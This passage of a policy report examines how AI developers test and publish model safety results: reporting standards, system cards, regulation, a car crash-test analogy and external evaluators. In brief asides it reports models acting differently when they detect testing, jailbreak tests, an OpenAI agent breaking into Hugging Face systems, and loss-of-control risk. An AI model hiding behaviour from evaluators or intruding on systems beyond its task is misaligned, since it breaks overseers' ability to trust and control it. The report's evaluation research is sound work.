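| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for long biology questions | Human scores on the virology test, and how OpenAI had changed the protocols test | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and the effect of using an easier format |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human scores on the virology test | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and an example from a private test about biological weapons |
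| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores on any of its tests |

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the overall comparison uses 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the remaining seven. For instance, none gave an example question or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

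Combined, the best practices from the three reports therefore met 16 of the 23 criteria (70%) at least in part. The protocols test in the o3 report met 55% of the criteria that applied to it. Developers could make their reports more informative by copying one another's reporting practices, without limiting which properties they test.

Details missing from system cards could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, so the scores on that test are not a fair comparison.

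OpenAI's virology result shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to choose one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not fully explain the different results.

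SecureBio recommended the harder format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have known about that advice when it wrote the report. For a model built for life-science research, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) now lists a virology test whose questions can have several correct answers.

### System cards in autumn 2026

More developers have published substantial documents since the Institute made its comparison. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, covers 28 models from nine developers. The models include Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, both from September 2026, and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The earlier cards were much shorter, and the Institute cites nothing past page 6 of the Grok 4 card.

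Length says little about safety testing, because some cards consist largely of capability benchmarks. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest on average. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the strongest models, still cover much the same subjects:

| | Anthropic's 2026 cards | OpenAI's 2026 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology, cyberattack, autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
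| Biology tests with counterparts elsewhere | Virology Capabilities Test | Virology troubleshooting, an adapted part of LAB-Bench |
| Private tests | Many of the life-science tests | Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench, tests based on users' conversations |
| Outside testers | METR, UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Gray Swan, Sequitur Research |
| Length | More than 200 pages for Fable 5.1 | About 28,000 words for GPT-6 Astra |

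The corrections to the June card show that Anthropic used the virology test to judge whether Claude Fable 5 had reached the first of the company's current thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The Fable 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz reviewed section by section, still covers cyberattacks in a separate chapter from the Responsible Scaling Policy tests.

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores are generally not comparable even with those in OpenAI's own earlier cards, because the company keeps changing its policies, graders and test questions. It therefore retests some older models and prints their new scores beside Astra's. It has also dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them.

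The choice of test prompts can favour a new model over an old one. Suppose each model gives a bad answer to 10% of 1,000 prompts. A tester keeps the 100 prompts on which the old model failed and gives them to both. If the models' failures are unrelated, the new model will fail on only about ten of them. It will score about 90% and the old model close to zero, although neither is safer.

A similar, though surely milder, problem affects one of Astra's tests of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI used other models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, and it acknowledges that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were therefore expected. A second test avoids much of this problem because the attacker adapts to the model's replies. Astra also did better than its predecessors on that test, which is stronger evidence that it is harder to jailbreak.

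Settings also differ between parts of the same card. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning level available to users, because most people use the model that way. It ran capability tests at the highest level to find the upper limit of what the model could do. Both choices are sensible, but readers could not fairly compare OpenAI's results with those of a company that used other settings.

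### When private tests are justified

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their tests private. Public questions can end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Publishing detailed questions and answers about making a weapon might help someone make one. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and a well-known test is presumably easier to recognise. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

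Some tests work only because they are private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. The test is very small, and OpenAI describes it as exploratory. If OpenAI marked each of the 21 predictions as right or wrong and a model got 70% right, the standard error would be 10 percentage points.

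These are reasons to withhold the questions, but most of the details STREAM calls for would reveal little about them. A company can report the number of questions, the model's settings and the experts' scores without helping anyone cheat or build a weapon. Reed and colleagues think even one example question would be useful, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary. Anthropic's report on its private biological weapons test did not make clear whether the 33 questions required simple facts or planning, which one example could have settled. Under STREAM, a company that withholds a detail for security reasons can provide confirmation from an outside party instead.

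An outside organisation can also keep a test's questions secret and run the test on several companies' models, which protects the test and still lets readers compare the results. SecureBio, for example, has used its own tests on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also shows that outside testers can find problems in time for developers to fix them. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release, and received its preliminary findings four days later. In one test, the model is asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. An early version rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection and ordinary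 users probably would not have got this help. A report that covered only the finished product would not have revealed the fault.

The need for secrecy justifies keeping test questions private, but it doesn't justify results that nobody can compare. Developers could keep their own tests and add a few that an outside organisation runs on everyone's models under the same conditions. Biology is the easiest place to start because four developers already use versions of the same virology test.

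### Harms outside the frameworks

The frameworks deal with severe harms, such as an attack that kills many people. Emotional dependence on a chatbot doesn't fit them well, because it may build up over months, affects one person at a time, and doesn't depend on the model reaching a particular level of ability. A company can therefore follow its framework exactly without ever testing for emotional dependence.

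OpenAI does test for it in a different part of its cards. The company introduced its first tests specifically for users under 18 in the August update. The Astra card reports on six subjects: emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, graphic violence, and dangerous activities and age-restricted goods. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage users of any age to depend on them.

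OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the benchmark MentalHealthBench and tests in which simulated users try to provoke a harmful response. Tests like these can show whether a model encourages dependence in a conversation, but measuring how many people become dependent would require following real users over time. OpenAI warns that the scores for teenagers come from unusually difficult cases and are not estimates of how often problems occur.

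Political manipulation is another harm outside the three standard capabilities. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on malicious influence campaigns, and Google DeepMind's framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. Social bias and energy use, which developers report on unevenly, also fall outside the three. The frameworks cover severe harms, so a poor result on bias or energy use is unlikely to trigger stronger safeguards the way a high score on a biology test can.

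Other developers can't run OpenAI's tests for teenagers on their own models. OpenAI bases the tests partly on real users' conversations, which it could hardly publish. A shared test of emotional dependence would probably need invented conversations, or an outside organisation that several developers trusted with real ones.

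## Should the law require particular tests?

A law could make developers test for harms that their own frameworks leave out, such as emotional dependence, and stop them from quietly dropping a test after a bad result. As of December 2026, the main rules on advanced AI in the European Union, the United States and China set out which risks developers should assess, how carefully they should test or what they must publish, but none prescribes a particular benchmark.

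| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they fix | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | A duty to evaluate the most advanced models | The developer |
| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | Voluntary | Four risks to assess, and the quality of the testing | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | The developer |
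| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025, recommended | 31 risks, the number of questions and the pass marks | The company offering the service |

### Europe names risks, and US states require disclosure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article does not list specific tests. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining providers in August 2026, a year after the duty began.

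The Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, goes into more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights.

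The Code also sets standards for the testing itself. The main one, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), is that testers must bring out as much of a model's ability as a likely attacker could, for example by giving it more computation, better tools or extra training. The text in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also calls for lighter evaluations during development, at points the company chooses, and a full assessment before launch. Signatories report their work to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, so the Code is less useful to customers who want to compare models.

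Naming a subject may be enough to change what developers test. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, about two months after the Commission published the Code. But the company may have planned the change anyway.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The law is meant to ease an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

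New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends required disclosure as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, finds signs of a wider consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks.

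Disclosure can expose weak testing, but it does little to fill gaps in what companies test. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, so a company could comply with it without testing its models for social bias.

### China's question bank

The Chinese standard comes closest to a required test. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), it lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. A company offering a generative AI service writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks.

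A model could do well on that test by refusing every question, so the standard includes a check on refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religious belief and gender. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, and the testing methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". But the standard supports the official process for registering AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft as a supporting document for binding 2023 regulations. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. Several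 of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard.

The required question bank doesn't make models comparable, because each company writes its own questions. If one company reports 97% and another 92%, the difference may come from the questions. The section on transparency also doesn't require companies to publish their pass rates.

The rules also leave room for a company to neglect a risk. They require at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. The company can put the remaining 870 of its 2,000 questions wherever it likes, including on risks its model already handles well.

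Age discrimination, for example, could account for as few as 50 of the 2,000 questions (2.5%) and 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse (4%). A random sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly precise average, with a standard error of about one percentage point at most, but a model that failed every question about age would usually still pass both tests if it did well on everything else.

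The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but the rules for building the two banks don't require companies to keep training questions separate from test questions, so a high score may partly reflect training on the test questions.

### Proposals in Congress

US federal law does not require frontier developers to run safety tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

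| Proposal | Who would test | Federal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

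Under all three, the regulator would work out the evaluations, so Congress would not have to pick tests. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act present this flexibility as a strength. Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her congressional office. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

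Other proposals differ on whether testing should be compulsory and whether states could go further. The draft Great American AI Act included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

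### The case for a fixed minimum suite

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to the Senate that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that independent evaluation should be compulsory. They didn't ask for particular benchmarks, but requiring every frontier developer to run a short suite of them would be one way to meet their demands.

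A fixed suite would remove the advantage that developers gain by choosing which scores to publish. In the earlier example with 20 tests, the apparent lead of 2.4 points would shrink to zero on average if a law fixed the five published tests in advance.

Developers also couldn't leave out a bad result without anyone noticing. If the suite had included MRCR and the requirement had covered announcements, Anthropic would have had to say in its announcement that Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on that test than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which had published nothing on dangerous capabilities by late 2025, would have had to start. No company would have to switch to a better test before its competitors, because the duty would apply to all of them on the same day.

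But regulators would have to standardize the settings as well as the tests to make scores comparable. Access to tools, for example, roughly doubled Claude Fable 5.1's score on a test of reading charts. If every model had to use the same tools and the same amount of computation, readers could compare the scores, but some models might do much better with software designed for them. Testers under the EU Code instead try to find the upper limit of each model's ability, which means adapting the settings to the model. Regulators could require one run with common settings and another with the best settings the developer can find, at roughly twice the cost.

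Lawmakers would also have to choose between requiring developers to publish their scores and requiring them to reach a pass mark. Published scores let readers judge for themselves whether 70%, say, is good enough. A pass mark can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it also gives developers a much stronger reason to train for the test and little reason to improve once they have passed.

### How quickly a required test would date

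A law that requires a particular test can outlast the test's usefulness. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. If Congress had passed a law that day requiring developers to report their scores on it, with the 18-month delay that most of the SAFE AI Act would have, the requirement would have taken effect on 13 February 2026, ten days before OpenAI advised developers to stop using the test.

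Regular reviews may not be frequent enough either. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. That is reasonable for a document about procedures. But the best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a list of benchmarks reviewed that rarely could be out of date much of the time.

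Numbers in a law can become outdated in the same way. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the Act's duties for such models would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

A required list could also make today's gaps permanent. If lawmakers had copied the most popular tests from 2025 announcements, developers would have had to report on mathematics, science and coding, but not on social bias. Adding the bias test BBQ would have helped only with the stereotypes it covers. A company criticized for any other kind of bias could reply that it had met the legal standard.

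In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, supported the FRONTIER Act and opposed fixed rules: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He prefers competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

These objections are much stronger against a list in a statute than against one that a regulator can change within weeks. China's standard avoids part of the problem by fixing the risks and the number of questions while the questions change every month. The 31 risks are harder to revise. The standard took effect 21 months after the February 2024 technical document it builds on.

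### Are the methods ready?

Updating a list of required tests quickly doesn't help if nobody knows how to measure the property they are meant to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is true of loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human oversight. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

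Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, therefore thinks that producing evidence matters more for now than verifying claims. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about a risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Rival companies could then try each other's methods, independent scientists could take part in debates about standards, and readers could judge the quality of the investigators' work. METR tried to work this way when it investigated how an OpenAI agent had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts.

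A White House agreement shows how auditing can begin before the standards it needs are in place. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so the auditors could wait for the standards, but each company will write its own.

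Cotra's argument is persuasive about loss of control but applies less well to some other properties. A company can publish how much it pays its data workers without any new science, and it can at least estimate the electricity a training run used. Biology tests are more mature than tests of loss of control, and several have scores from human experts for comparison. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describes safety benchmarks as still in development but proposes using them alongside measures of capability to identify systemic risks.

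The disagreement is also partly about timing. Cotra expects the industry will probably need shared technical standards for loss of control, enforced on every company and across borders. Until then, a law could require developers to publish their methods and evidence without setting a pass mark. Cotra calls on companies to publish more but doesn't propose such a law. The decline in environmental reporting suggests that voluntary publication may not be enough.

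### The crash test that cars passed on one side

Car safety offers a precedent for how manufacturers respond to a narrow test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which the outer 25% of a car's front on the driver's side hits a barrier at 40 mph. Such crashes are dangerous because the impact misses the main structure at the front of a typical car.

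In response, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good", according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side that had all earned a "good" rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well.

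| Provisional rating on the passenger's side | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In the passenger-side test, the RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the passenger's door opened. IIHS's *Small overlap front* records that Toyota had reinforced the driver's side in later model years but not the passenger's side. In 2014, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States.

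Some carmakers had strengthened both sides. The Tucson, Encore and CR-V held up about equally well on each, though the Encore lost its top rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more vehicles quickly, since many cars carry only a driver.

An older IIHS test, which involves 40% of the car's front, did not leave the same gap. IIHS runs it on the driver's side too, but countries where drivers sit on the right test the opposite side, and many manufacturers design one car for both markets. When IIHS ran this test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did well. This is an argument against every government requiring the same AI test. If the EU and China tested for the same risk in different ways, a developer selling in both markets would find it harder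 to prepare for only one version of the test.

IIHS closed the gap by adding a test. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a rating of "good" or "acceptable" on the passenger's side to win the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. None of the midsize cars IIHS tested in 2017 had a poor or marginal structure on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs all along, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

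When a car's two sides get different ratings, IIHS now uses the lower one as the combined rating, according to its *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid*. China could apply the same principle in its standard by setting a pass mark for each of the 31 risks. A model that failed every question about age discrimination would then fail the test.

No law required the small-overlap test, so the case is evidence about narrow tests in general, including the voluntary ones that AI developers now choose. One of the dangers is greater for AI. Stronger steel protects the driver in a real crash, but a model that has memorised the answers to a test may be no safer or more capable than before. On the other hand, a tester can put new questions to a model fairly cheaply, whereas IIHS had to wreck another vehicle to check the other side.

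The comparison with cars is weakest when it comes to finding what the tests miss. A car has an obvious second side to test, and official records count passenger deaths. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail, and many failures, such as worse answers for speakers of a dialect, don't appear in any statistics.

### Between a fixed list and no list

Lawmakers could name the subjects that developers must cover and let developers choose the tests, as the EU Code does. A list of subjects should last much longer than a list of benchmarks, because biological weapons will still be dangerous after today's virology tests are saturated. This approach helps most with closing coverage gaps, provided that lawmakers choose the subjects well. It does much less to make developers' results comparable, since Western developers already cover biology and cyberattack but mostly with different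 tests. A law could reduce this problem by requiring one common test for each subject and requiring developers to report the details listed in the STREAM reporting standard.

Regulators could also keep developers from knowing in advance which test they will face. When IIHS tests the strength of a car's roof, it picks the driver's or passenger's side at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both, as Mays explained on Cars.com.

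Suppose a regulator listed 20 subjects and tested each new model on four of them, drawn at random. A developer that neglected one subject would have a 20% chance of exposure with each release. If it released 12 models in a year, roughly the average for the developers that Baack and colleagues followed, it would have about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of avoiding exposure all year, compared with 80% for a developer that released only one. The penalty also matters. If neglecting the subject saved a developer $1 million, a 20% chance of exposure would deter it only if exposure cost more than $5 million.

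Random draws make comparison harder, because two models may be tested on different subjects. The regulator could use the same draw for every model released in a given quarter, but developers with later release dates would then have time to prepare. Secret questions avoid this problem and make memorisation less likely, though someone has to write them, guard them and replace any that leak.

A rule to "report or explain why not" would deal more directly with tests that disappear between releases. A regulator would publish a list of tests, and developers could skip any of them if they publicly explained why. OpenAI could have cited its published audit of faulty tasks to explain why it dropped SWE-bench Verified. xAI would have had to explain why it announced Grok 4.1 without any scores for mathematics, science or coding. The EU Code already has a similar rule for safety frameworks, under which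 a company that changes its framework must add a note on how and why. Extending this to tests would add perhaps a page to each release.

The main risk is that companies would give empty explanations, such as "not relevant to this product". A regulator could accept only a few reasons and ask for evidence of each. To skip a test as saturated, a developer might have to show that several leading models had scored above a set level. To skip it as flawed, the developer would need an audit of the questions. If it had already run the test, it should have to publish the score as well as the reason. Otherwise a company could advertise a test while its results were good and call the test flawed only after its results got worse, as may have happened with MRCR.

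## Who should choose and run the tests?

If a law names only the subjects, someone still has to write the questions, run the models and publish the scores. Developers now do most of this. Universities, industry consortia, governments, non-profits and other companies also run tests, and any of them could take on more of the work. They differ in how they pick tests, who funds them and how much they can see of a model and its developer.

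### The organisations that already test models

| Tester | Who picks the tests | Who pays | Usual access | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | University researchers | The university and research funders | Mostly what a customer gets | Accuracy, bias, toxicity and four other qualities, in the 2022 version |
| AILuminate (MLCommons) | Working groups from companies and universities | Members and sponsors | What a customer gets | 12 kinds of harmful answer |
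| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | UK taxpayers | Some unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Cyberattack, biology and chemistry, loss of control |
| US CAISI | Government staff | US taxpayers | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Cyberattack, biology and chemistry, comparisons with Chinese models |
| METR | Its own researchers | Donors | From public models to internal company data | Autonomy, automated AI research, misbehaviour |
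| Epoch AI | Its own researchers | Donors and clients | Mostly what a customer gets | Mathematics, science, coding |
| Artificial Analysis | Company staff | Business customers | Mostly what a customer gets | Reasoning, coding, agents, speed and price |
| Arena | Visitors, who write the prompts | Businesses, including AI developers | Released models, and unreleased ones under anonymous names | Visitors' preferences |

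HELM shows how broad an academic test suite can be, and the fees for testing commercial models were modest in 2022. Testing agents that work for hours on a single task costs far more, so a university would struggle to test every new release as broadly.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Nvidia, released AILuminate in December 2024 to test how models respond to prompts about subjects such as self-harm, hate and privacy. Developers could practise on 12,000 public prompts, while the official test used another 12,000 that they could not see. Companies that help write a test have an interest in its results, but they would also find it hard to dismiss a test they helped to design.

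Governments can handle secret material and don't need to sell anything, but their priorities can change with politics. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized crime and national security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also concentrates on security, so neither body is an obvious choice to run a test of social bias.

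Non-profits can choose subjects that no customer would pay for, though some also take money from developers. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created. Commercial testers depend on their customers, who mostly want to know which model to buy.

If outside organizations chose and ran the tests, developers could no longer pick flattering ones, but the tests would not necessarily cover more. Stanford HAI notes in the 2026 AI Index that public testing platforms also concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Platforms have reason to favor such tests, since software can mark them cheaply and readers want to know which model is the most capable. A new platform that left out the familiar tests would also find it harder to attract readers. For a suite to cover dialects or stereotypes, someone has to make that part of the tester's job and pay for it.

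### What a tester needs to see

Coverage also depends on access. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model's mathematics or Slovenian, but testing some other properties requires the company's help.

| Property | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding, social bias, languages | The released model |
| Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks | A version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
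| Misbehaviour while a model is in development | Earlier versions, logs and conversations with staff |
| Energy used in training, pay of data workers | Company records |

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has been working to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if companies accept the argument, but the example does support it.

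An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement and compared it to regulators placing supervisors in banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

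- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or customers' privacy.
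- Companies can't retaliate against evaluators, whose funding continues even after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

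Developers have tended to describe a narrower role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says third parties can confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. An outsider who only checks claims will not examine properties the developer has made no claims about.

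### Evaluation Cards

Outside results are of little use if readers can't find them or tell what they mean. *Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 project that found how rarely two organisations report the same result, is an attempt to build a shared record. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to decide what information should accompany a score. Their software collects results from public sources, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and adds information about the benchmark. Developers don't have to fill in another form, which should help, because few adopted earlier templates.

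Every score on a card has a path of up to five levels: the benchmark family, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. For instance, the path for GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on "MATH" identifies it as accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A reader can then see that another company's "MATH" score comes from a different part of the test.

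The card also shows four signals. Reuel and colleagues applied them to their whole collection of results, which covers 635 benchmarks.

| Signal | What a reader learns | What the collection showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether anyone could repeat the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Completeness | How well the sources document the benchmark | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information, equal to about 3 of 28 fields |
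| Provenance | Who reported the score, and the benchmark's known risks | 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from one party only |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or testers agree | Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups with several organisations |

Readers can choose a research version of the card, which lists the missing settings by name, or a summary version with a plain statement that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. The cards give no grades or pass marks, so a developer that leaves out a setting faces only the embarrassment of readers seeing the gap.

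The temperature setting was missing from 93.9% of results. Every result from tests of agents lacked the plan the agent followed and the limits on its work. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The figure for developers may be too low, because the software could have missed settings in a long PDF. Anthropic's system cards, for example, state the effort level for some results.

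For the 98.2% of results with only one source, that source was usually an outsider, such as a university leaderboard, rather than the developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Anyone who wants to check a developer's score against an outsider's can do so for only 180 of 49,865 pairs, or 0.4%.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a mathematics contest with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, so two careful testers could easily get scores far enough apart to set off the warning.

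Audit Cards, an earlier proposal, record who carried out an evaluation, what access they had and who reviewed their work. That information matters most for embedded evaluators, whose findings outsiders usually can't reproduce.

### What companies do with the findings

Finding a problem doesn't ensure that the company fixes it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could amount to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

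The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and looked for a public response to each. A response counted only if the company described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

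The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider, would count as not having responded. OpenAI quickly replaced an early version of GPT-6.2 after SecureBio's tests, which suggests that some fixes happen without public notice. Still, customers and regulators can't rely on an undocumented fix, and the tester may not be able to confirm that it worked.

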